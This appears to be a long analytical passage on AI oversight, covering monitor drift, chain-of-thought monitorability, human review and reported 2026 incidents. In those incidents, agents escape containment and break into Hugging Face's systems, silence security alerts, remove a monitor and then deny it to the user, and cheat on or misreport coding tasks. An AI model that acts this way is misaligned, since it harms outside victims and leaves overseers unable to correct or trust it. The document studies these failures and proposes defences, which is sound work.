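In the extreme case, an activity has no monitor at all, so it produces no flags and therefore no examples. Diario TI reports that the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, began during internal cybersecurity tests where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that the incident had exposed a gap. It shows how a developer can lack evidence about activities it does not monitor, although this was a failure of coverage rather than drift.

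OpenAI checks some of what its monitors clear. It samples the traffic that its probes pass over, and it also runs auditor agents, which have considerable computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. OpenAI says these agents change the task and the environment, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. When an audit exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed test from it.

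Audits of this kind can supply examples that everyday traffic would not, including failures too rare to appear there. How much they correct the bias depends on whether the auditors and the monitors miss the same kinds of failure, and on what evidence OpenAI uses to validate the findings. The bias follows from how a developer collects the data, so no experiment is needed to establish that it exists, but its size in any working monitor is unknown.

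### Staff raise the threshold to reduce alarms

Many monitors score each case and send an alert when the score passes a threshold. Staff who spend their days dismissing false alarms have good reason to raise the threshold. They base this decision on a record of which alerts wasted their time, and a higher threshold shortens their queue.

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 real problems and raises 910 false alarms. Each increase in its threshold halves the false alarms and loses 5 per cent of the remaining catches. After three increases, the team receives about 190 alerts instead of 1,000, and the share that are real has risen from 9 to 40 per cent, but the monitor now misses 23 problems instead of 10.

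This may be the right decision. A team that can read only 200 alerts a week gains little from receiving 1,000, and it may read more carefully if it receives only 200. But staff deal with false alarms every day, while the harm from a miss may never reach them. If they base each adjustment only on the alerts they received, they can't tell when to stop.

Before adopting a new threshold, the developer can rescore confirmed incidents to see how many it would miss. The developer can also review a sample of cases just below the threshold. If many of them are real, the threshold is too high. This drift is easier to reverse than drift that affects training, provided the developer keeps the scores, because it can lower the threshold and recover the old cases.

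False alarms have already limited OpenAI's use of paging. But The Indian Express reported that the company's September guidelines call for live monitoring with high *recall*, the share of real problems that a monitor catches. This does not show that any company's thresholds have risen gradually. A recall target would help prevent such a rise, but only if the developer measures recall on problems that the monitor did not select.

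### The agent learns to satisfy the monitor

A monitor's performance can also decline when nobody changes the monitor. If a developer rewards an agent for avoiding flags, training produces an agent that the monitor flags less often. The agent may have stopped misbehaving, or it may be misbehaving in ways the monitor does not detect, and it earns the same reward either way.

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's summary of research by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes experiments in which penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. A developer looking only at the number of cases the monitor flagged would have concluded that the training had worked.

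Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect, even if the monitor's verdicts aren't used in training. Suppose version A misbehaves in 100 sessions and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them, while version B misbehaves in 200 and the monitor catches 40 per cent. Version A produces 90 flags and version B produces 80. A developer that released the version with fewer flags would choose the one that misbehaves twice as often.

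Even a developer that keeps flags out of the reward, as OpenAI does, will consult them when deciding what to do with a training run, since ignoring them would be hard to justify. Those decisions probably exert much less pressure than a reward would, because a run involves only a few of them but a vast number of rewarded attempts. Still, if staff repeatedly modify a run until the flags stop, they may select for behaviour that the monitor misses. This is an inference from how selection works, and OpenAI has not reported such an effect.

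The warning sign is disagreement between different kinds of evidence. If flags based on an agent's written reasoning become rarer while network logs and finished work show as much misconduct as before, the drop probably means that the agent's reasoning reveals less, not that its behavior has improved.

Research from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how easily models could conceal their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities that tested *controllability*, the ability to shape the chain of thought on instruction, for instance by solving a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Scores across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, with most below 10 per cent, whereas the same models could control their final answers between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's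 GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3 per cent on chains of thought 10,000 characters long.

That study also found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards reduced controllability more than tenfold. This is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary training doesn't have to teach concealment. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

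In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. It also found that models can work out more without writing down their reasoning when their base models predict text better or when some changes are made to their architecture. The researchers called both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

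The two findings on reinforcement learning can both be true if its effect depends on the details of the training, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for the next. Controllability measures only what a model can do when asked. A model could have this ability without ever using it to hide anything, and might still leave out something important even if it had little deliberate control.

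Measurements taken during training are similarly mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* tracked two of OpenAI's large training runs and found no material decline in monitorability overall. But on tasks the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and monitorability fell, which an average across all tasks would have hidden.

### What it would take to measure drift

If a monitor's detection rate falls, the monitor may have got worse or the agent may have become harder to read. Comparing today's rate with last year's cannot show which, because the monitor and the agent have usually both changed. To find out, a developer needs to run both the old and new monitors on confirmed incidents from both the old and new agents.

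Suppose the old monitor catches 90 per cent of the old agent's incidents and 75 per cent of the new agent's, while the new monitor catches 85 and 70 per cent. Detection has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, with 15 points of the drop due to the change in agent and 5 to the change in monitor. Retraining the new monitor on the old one's labels would address neither part of the drop. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of incidents contain similar kinds of problem, which may be hard to arrange when the new agent does different work.

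OpenAI has published part of what such a comparison requires. It ran the same monitorability tests on several of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and added the results to their system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. It also released data and code so that other developers could use the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the evaluations can test whether some agents are harder to monitor and whether stronger monitors extract more from the same record.

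These results track changes in the agents, not how many real problems the company's working monitors have missed over time. Without published detection rates for those monitors, outsiders cannot measure whether they have drifted.

For *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could deteriorate. They concluded that oversight is likely to deteriorate unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. The experts disagreed on several points, including whether models will shift to reasoning that people cannot read. The report's ratings are judgements about future risk and cannot replace measurements of existing monitors.

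A fixed set of tests will also go out of date, because models get better at recognising artificial environments, and a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation may be an obvious test to the next. OpenAI found that models prone to thinking about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. The models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often they would misbehave.

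Outside assessors can check for misbehaviour without depending on the developer's own monitors. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR search its largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article, reports that METR may set its own priorities within that run but that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of the monitors. A single assessment of this kind can estimate how much the monitors miss now, but the assessors would have to repeat it to find out whether the monitors are drifting.

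### Models assess their successors

The same problem can affect the evidence a developer uses to decide whether a new model is safe. AI models already help produce that evidence. OpenAI's auditor agents look for misbehaviour in other models, and in some of OpenAI's tests a language model simulates the responses of the software an agent is using. If the new model comes from the same line as the models that test it, they may share assumptions about what counts as a problem.

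*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that uses each generation of AI agents to research the safety of the next. Agent N and its human colleagues gather evidence about Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

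People still make most of the important judgements at the early stage. The agents improve scores on safety measures, generate test environments and monitor outputs, while people choose the goals and decide what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's auditing tool Petri as an example of agents generating test environments, and a staff survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of people contributing to the overall judgement. At a later stage, agents would devise the measures and write the assessments themselves.

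Their argument holds even if no agent sabotages the work. It depends on research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding how far results from a small, artificial model apply to a large one. If developers train agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. This resembles the case of the agent trained to avoid its monitor's flags, except that the monitor is a person. Adding human approval to a loop therefore does not guarantee an outside reference, particularly if the developer trains on that approval.

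Even a study without errors leaves some uncertainty, and these uncertainties are correlated if studies share a method or an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming but rely on the same theory of how such agents work. Even if each paper is sound, a reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

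Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of the new agent scheming start out even, and that each paper doubles the odds that it is not. Ten independent papers would make those odds 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that, even after all ten papers, there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory they share is wrong and they provide no evidence. In that case the risk is still 50 per cent, so the overall risk is about 5 per cent (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5). That is roughly fifty times the figure a reader would get by assuming the papers were independent, and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce the risk.

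A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. The problem gets worse if agents invent the measures that later agents try to improve, because a flaw in a measure will spread to all the research that relies on it.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples from current systems, but they have not run an experiment on a chain of agents. They cite test results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These results show that models sometimes produce misleading work, but not that the mistakes will build up from one generation to the next. The paper also acknowledges that many of today's errors are fairly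 easy to catch.

Human research is full of errors too, and science has progressed anyway because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that safety research on very powerful systems may not get the chance to correct its errors, since the first sign of an overconfident assessment could be a catastrophe. Their argument is weaker for today's systems. The Hugging Face incident was serious, but OpenAI was able to investigate it, change its monitoring and test the new monitoring on what had happened.

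### Retraining that works

Retraining can improve a monitor if the new examples include problems that the old one missed. In the earlier formula, suppose each new version learns to catch half of its predecessor's misses because investigators found them by other means. If it still loses 5 per cent of the problems its predecessor caught, the detection rate will settle at about 91 per cent instead of falling. If verified examples also reduce that loss to 1 per cent, the rate will settle at about 98 per cent.

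OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is a partial example. After expanding its monitoring, the company replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. According to Diario TI, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real attack breached Hugging Face. This is a large improvement over having no monitor there.

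The replay is weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the system, nobody outside the company has published a check of the result, and much of the gain may have come from wider coverage rather than better detection. A fairer test would use incidents that OpenAI did not use to improve the system. Taylor and colleagues raised similar concerns about methods that train models to be better monitors. Many of the experts they interviewed thought these methods could become central to oversight with enough effort, but most of the methods are at an early stage, and it is uncertain whether the training will carry over to real use.

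### Keeping some signals out of training

To guard against an agent learning to satisfy its monitor, a developer can set aside some evidence and never use it to reward the agent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies this principle to the chain of thought. Its guidelines are early, and the company expects to revise them. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express. Graders are the programs that score an agent's work during reinforcement learning, so a grader that cannot read the reasoning cannot directly reward an agent for making it look innocent.

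*Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a model's reasoning is worth protecting because it may contain things that training discourages the model from saying in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. That advantage may disappear if the developer penalises the same content in the reasoning.

The protection is incomplete. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. They also recommend that graders penalise agents that exploit their test environments. Without that penalty, training would reward cheating, but the penalty leaves an agent's actions under pressure from training, so a monitor that judges actions in much the same way as the graders may gradually become less informative. Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to preserve it, since the November study linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater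 control over reasoning.

Staff can also bring a reserved signal into training by accident. Suppose a developer keeps one monitor separate from training, finds that it flags a new model, and adjusts the training until the flags disappear. No grader used the monitor's verdicts, but the developer has still selected a model that the monitor doesn't flag. It would be safer to investigate the flags, correct the cause, and test the model on new incidents. The developer can still use the original incidents to check for old failures, but they become less reliable as evidence about new failures each time they guide a change.

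## When a warning never reaches a person

Even a monitor that has not drifted protects nobody if no one acts on its warnings. For a warning to help, a monitor must be running on the work in question and detect the problem. The signal must then be rated severe enough, reach someone with the power to intervene, and lead that person to act.

As an invented example, suppose there is a signal for 90 per cent of real problems, and that rating, delivery and action each succeed 90 per cent of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded. Only 66 per cent of problems (0.9⁴) would then lead to action. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent would increase that share to only 72 per cent, and if delivery always failed, no problems would lead to action, however good the monitor was.

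OpenAI disclosed incidents in July, September and October 2026 that broke or tested different parts of this chain.

### July: no monitor on the evaluation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning of agents in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding, but not in these evaluations. It had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off a safeguard that blocks an agent's actions, but not to go without a monitor that only reads the record, since such a monitor would not have affected the score.

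Other signals did exist, and most of them reached people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out the sequence.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
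| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server | Staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' access, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

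The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

A person received the 27 June alert. The responders worked out that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but still let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the next alert did not know that the agents had a message board. They repaired the server and closed the weaknesses they knew about. This was a reasonable response to a security fault, but it did nothing about agents that had learned to work together without permission.

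Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in its summary that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it wrote only that they could have.

Hugging Face also discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection partly because its responders found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Outside evidence like this is valuable, but here it came from the victim after the damage was done.

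### The replay

In OpenAI's replay of the incident, its expanded monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is the company's own reconstruction, made with hindsight, but it suggests that the agents' records contained enough evidence for a monitor to raise the alarm in time. OpenAI also tried Auto-Review, a separate safeguard in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record the company tested.

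However, the replay could test only the steps up to an alert's arrival. Nobody in the replay had to decide whether to interrupt a run that colleagues were waiting for. In June, the people who faced that decision let the run continue. The June alert was real, so OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for critical alerts would have required a pause if someone had rated the alert critical.

### September: a person within 18 minutes

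On 20 September, a model in training escaped onto the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. In the July case, by contrast, more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the decision to stop the evaluation.

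Because a person was involved, the team could investigate while the run was still going, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* points out. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

Software could probably have ended that one run just as well, but the wider pause required someone to judge that one model's escape cast doubt on the containment of the others, and that checking was worth losing 11 days of work. It is impossible to say what harm this prevented, if any. The model's access was limited, and nobody knows what it would have done with more time.

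The September alert also came from frontier training, which by October was the only work whose alerts could page staff outside working hours. The alerts of 27 June, a Saturday, and of 5 July, 19 July and 20 September, all Sundays, would have waited until Monday under a system that notified staff only on weekdays. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening and read at nine on Monday morning is 63 hours old, about twice the head start that OpenAI's monitors gained in the replay.

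### October: agents that weakened the monitoring

In October, OpenAI's agents changed the monitoring itself. OpenAI reported two cases on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Both happened during routine coding work inside the company. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, gives the dates.

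On 3 October, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed the alerts meant for the security team. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from the software it was working on, then told the user it had not. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October.

The first case was a failure of delivery and the second a failure of coverage. Neither was rated P0, the level that pages the Security team immediately, and nothing stopped the runs automatically. Even a P0 rating might not have paged anyone, because OpenAI had paging turned off for its internal coding traffic when it described the system later that month.

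The ratings are understandable if they reflect the damage done. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. But losing a monitor also makes later damage harder to detect, so the absence of visible harm becomes less reassuring. A scale that counts only visible harm would still give a disabled monitor a low score.

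The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. Monitoring still covered the agent, but not the software it had launched. OpenAI already required monitoring for such work but failed to enforce it.

OpenAI found that in both October cases the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it and look for excuses. To find out, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, which would presumably compare how agents treat monitoring with how they treat other requirements. It also plans to rerun agents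 from the same point in a task and examine the models' internal activations.

Whether the agents drop monitoring more often than they drop other requirements will affect how OpenAI trains its models. Clearer instructions may be enough if they do not, but will not solve the problem if they single monitoring out. The alert system can be designed before this is known, because an agent that cannot change where alerts go cannot silence them, whatever its reasons.

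### Three reports from one company

These cases show that each part of the chain can fail, even at a company with an unusually elaborate monitoring system, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI chose which incidents to publish from those it had discovered, so an escape that triggered no monitor and left no other trace would be missing. One fast response is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to estimate a success rate.

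The cases also don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that monitors less or publishes less would have fewer publicly known incidents of this kind.

The evidence for July is the strongest of the three because some of it comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the attack independently, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The public evidence for September and October comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

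An outside test by METR and Redwood found problems in the monitoring system that none of the three incidents had revealed. They tested the version in use up to 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. Diario TI reports that about 10 per cent of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of the problems in the traffic it reviewed, and problems were spread evenly across all the traffic, it would have caught 81 per cent overall.

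This test was a three-week pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. METR originally wrote in its summary that OpenAI had fixed all the weaknesses, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. Outsiders should likewise treat the October fixes as promises until someone has tested them.

### Finding work that has no monitor

A developer can look for gaps in coverage by comparing a list of the jobs that are receiving output from a model with a list of the jobs whose records are reaching a monitor. Any job on the first list but not the second is running unmonitored. The first list has to come from the systems that run the models, because an unmonitored job doesn't appear in the monitor's records.

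After July, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the October cases, it said it would also require a *safety case* for the monitoring of every category of work, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the monitoring is adequate. It plans to automatically terminate any work that falls short. This should help with software that agents launch themselves, as long as the check runs somewhere the agents cannot alter, and not in code they are editing.

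### Keeping the alert route out of the agent's reach

An agent's work has to produce the records that a monitor reads, but the agent doesn't need any control over who receives the monitor's alerts. The developer can keep the list of recipients and the program that contacts them in a separate system that the agent can't access, and require human approval for changes to either.

OpenAI's first fix, Help Net Security reports, was to update Auto-Review, which it requires for all internal use of its coding agent, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, and it now has specific instructions about monitoring. The update will probably help, but it makes the alerts depend on one model recognising what another is doing, and the two may have the same blind spots. An access restriction does not depend on a person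 or model judging each case.

A developer can also compare the number of serious findings that its monitors record with the number of alerts that staff receive. In the first October case, this comparison would have shown serious findings but no alerts. It needs no new model and very little computing power.

### Sending a test alert

A silent alarm may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken. The developer can tell the difference by regularly sending a harmless test alert along the whole route to the recipient, who confirms receiving it. If each route is tested once an hour, a broken one goes unnoticed for an hour at most.

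The test has to follow the same route as a real alert from that job. In the first October case, the agent suppressed the alerts for the work it was doing, so a general test of the company's paging system could have succeeded even though that job's alerts were not getting through. The receiving end also needs a schedule of expected tests, so that a missing test raises an alarm instead of going unnoticed.

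Similarly, OpenAI's August plan adds automated probers that regularly test whether the company's controls work as intended, and decoys that raise an alert if an agent touches them. These would test whether the system detects a problem. A full test would also check that a person receives the alert, and would occasionally have that person practise stopping a run.

### Stopping when the review fails

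A developer also has to decide whether work should continue when the review system breaks down. A system that is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, which means nine hours of unreviewed activity if work continues, or nine hours of lost research time if it stops.

Such failures may not happen at random, so the two options are less evenly matched than that comparison suggests. In early July, the agents used OpenAI's shared server so heavily that it stopped working. The server was not a monitoring system, but the episode shows that agents can overload the infrastructure around them without anyone intending it. If an agent's misbehaviour can also disable its review, a system that keeps running without review will leave the agent unobserved when it most needs watching. For high-risk research, stopping when review fails is therefore the better default.

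OpenAI adopted this default in Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs, which it announced on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the job submits whenever it requests output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission to continue. A researcher or a monitor can stop a job by withdrawing that permission through Control Room, and the model then produces nothing more for it.

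This can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to frontier research in November and would cover other research within days. It also reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

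OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models because its research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly. This placement should also prevent an agent from removing the mechanism by rewriting the code of its own job, a protection the monitoring lacked in October.

Refusing requests when Control Room fails does not protect against a monitor failure. If a monitor stopped working while Control Room was still working, the job would keep its permission unless the developer had made that permission depend on the monitor. The developer could do this by making permission expire every few minutes unless the monitor confirms that it is still receiving the job's records. The confirmation would also have to show that alerts are reaching people, since the monitor in the first October case was working normally when its warnings stopped getting through.

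The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, about 18 minutes passed before a person started to review the alert. If that person had ordered a stop immediately, Control Room's delay would have been about 3 per cent of the total. Letting monitors give the order would save more time, but some false alarms would then cause work to be lost. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures for how often it has used the system and how many of the stops were mistaken.

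Cutting off the model may also leave the job's other processes running, according to CIOL, although they can get no more output from the model. A program that an agent has already started could therefore keep running without the agent. In July, agents running on a different model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get back into OpenAI's systems, so responders who stop a job still have to look for whatever it left in place.

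## What a human reviewer adds and how human review fails

Sending a person an alert helps only if they do something the software would not have done. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June alert, but after the September alert they halted far more than the run that was flagged. A reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the machine, drawing on knowledge outside the record, questioning the rule itself, and using their authority to stop the work. But a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may repeat its mistakes.

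### Mistakes of a different kind

In comparisons so far, people are often no more accurate than current models, but they tend to be wrong about different cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to 416 paid raters and two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Many of the questions resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three raters got 62.5 per cent right, and Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors.

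If someone had always known whether to believe the committee or Sonnet, the pair would have reached 78.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues tested rules for making this kind of choice across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. A safety team can avoid part of this problem by acting on a flag from either reviewer, but it will then have more false alarms.

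How much people add depends on the task and the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and that combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. In Shi's study, people corrected the model relatively often on questions about deception, but on questions about bias and fairness the model was more often right where people were wrong.

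A less accurate person can still be a useful partner to a machine. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that a person paired with a machine could outperform a combination of machines even when each machine was more accurate than the person.

People may help least when several machines fail together. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 diagnostic cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who responded did too. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are consistent with the theory that some cases are hard for everyone.

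### Knowledge, rules and authority

In practice, a person's knowledge from outside the transcript can settle a case, but these experiments provide little evidence about this because they gave people and models the same questions. For example, if an agent borrowed a colleague's login, she knows whether she gave permission, but a monitor can't learn this from the transcript if nobody wrote it down.

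But a reviewer adds only what they happen to know. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July alerts, for instance, did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

A person can also notice a danger that nobody asked about, or decide that the rule is wrong, while software given a narrow instruction may do neither. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models written radiology cases in which a lung nodule appeared alongside a life-threatening finding. When asked for everything significant, the models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned that finding in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

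People are vulnerable to the same effect. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla researchers had inserted. In another, 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second model given an open-ended question recovered every finding the first had left out. Asking an open question therefore seems to matter more here than whether the reviewer is human. A developer that asks its staff only whether an alert deserves a P0 rating may lose much of the benefit of asking a person.

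A person with the right role can decide that a monitor's guidance needs rewriting, whereas the monitor only applies it. Xu and colleagues argue that people have to make such judgements because they depend on what people want, particularly in unfamiliar situations. This argument supports giving people the decision, but it doesn't show that they will decide well.

Reviewers get their authority to act from the organisation. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could watch autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Even reviewers who can stop a system may hesitate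 to do so. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, told the same workshop that hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative discourage people from raising safety concerns.

### When a less accurate reviewer helps

Suppose a machine misses 10 per cent of real problems and a person misses 30 per cent. The person is three times as likely to miss a problem, but could still catch many that the machine misses. For reviewers with miss rates p and q, the share that both miss is

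P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is again the correlation between their misses. If the miss rates are equal, this becomes the earlier formula for two monitors. Here, pq is 3 per cent and the square root is about 0.137, so a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.137, or about 4.4 per cent.

| Reviewer added to the machine | Reviewer's own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
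| None | – | – | 10% |
| A similar machine | 10% | 0.64 | 6.8% |
| A person who judges separately | 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| A person who tends to defer | 30% | 0.5 | 9.9% |
| A person who copies every verdict | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The person who judges separately catches more than half of what the machine misses and is a better second reviewer than the similar machine. If the person starts to defer to the machine and the correlation rises to 0.5, that advantage almost disappears. With these miss rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.51, because the problems that both reviewers miss cannot outnumber those that the machine misses.

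The reviewer who copies every one of the machine's verdicts has a miss rate of 10 per cent instead of 30. A developer that graded its reviewers only on accuracy would conclude that they had improved, even though they no longer caught anything the machine missed.

With these miss rates, the person does better than the similar machine only if the correlation is below about 0.28. Shi measured a correlation of 0.41, which would leave 8.6 per cent of problems undetected. That correlation covers every kind of error on a set of difficult questions, so it is not an estimate for monitoring, but it suggests that 0.1 is optimistic. At the same correlation, a more skilled person who missed only 10 per cent of problems would reduce the joint miss rate from 8.6 to 4.7 per cent.

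All of this assumes that the person also sees cases the machine has cleared. If the person sees only the machine's alerts and can dismiss them, as mostly happens in a chain like OpenAI's, the share of problems missed rises to about 36 per cent at a correlation of 0.1. That person reduces false alarms and can stop the harm in cases they recognise, but can't catch the problems the machine missed.

### How strongly people defer

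*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

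Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

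The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Its error rate of 12 in 40 was also deliberately high. A real system that made fewer mistakes might earn more trust, so radiologists might be even less likely to question the mistakes it did make.

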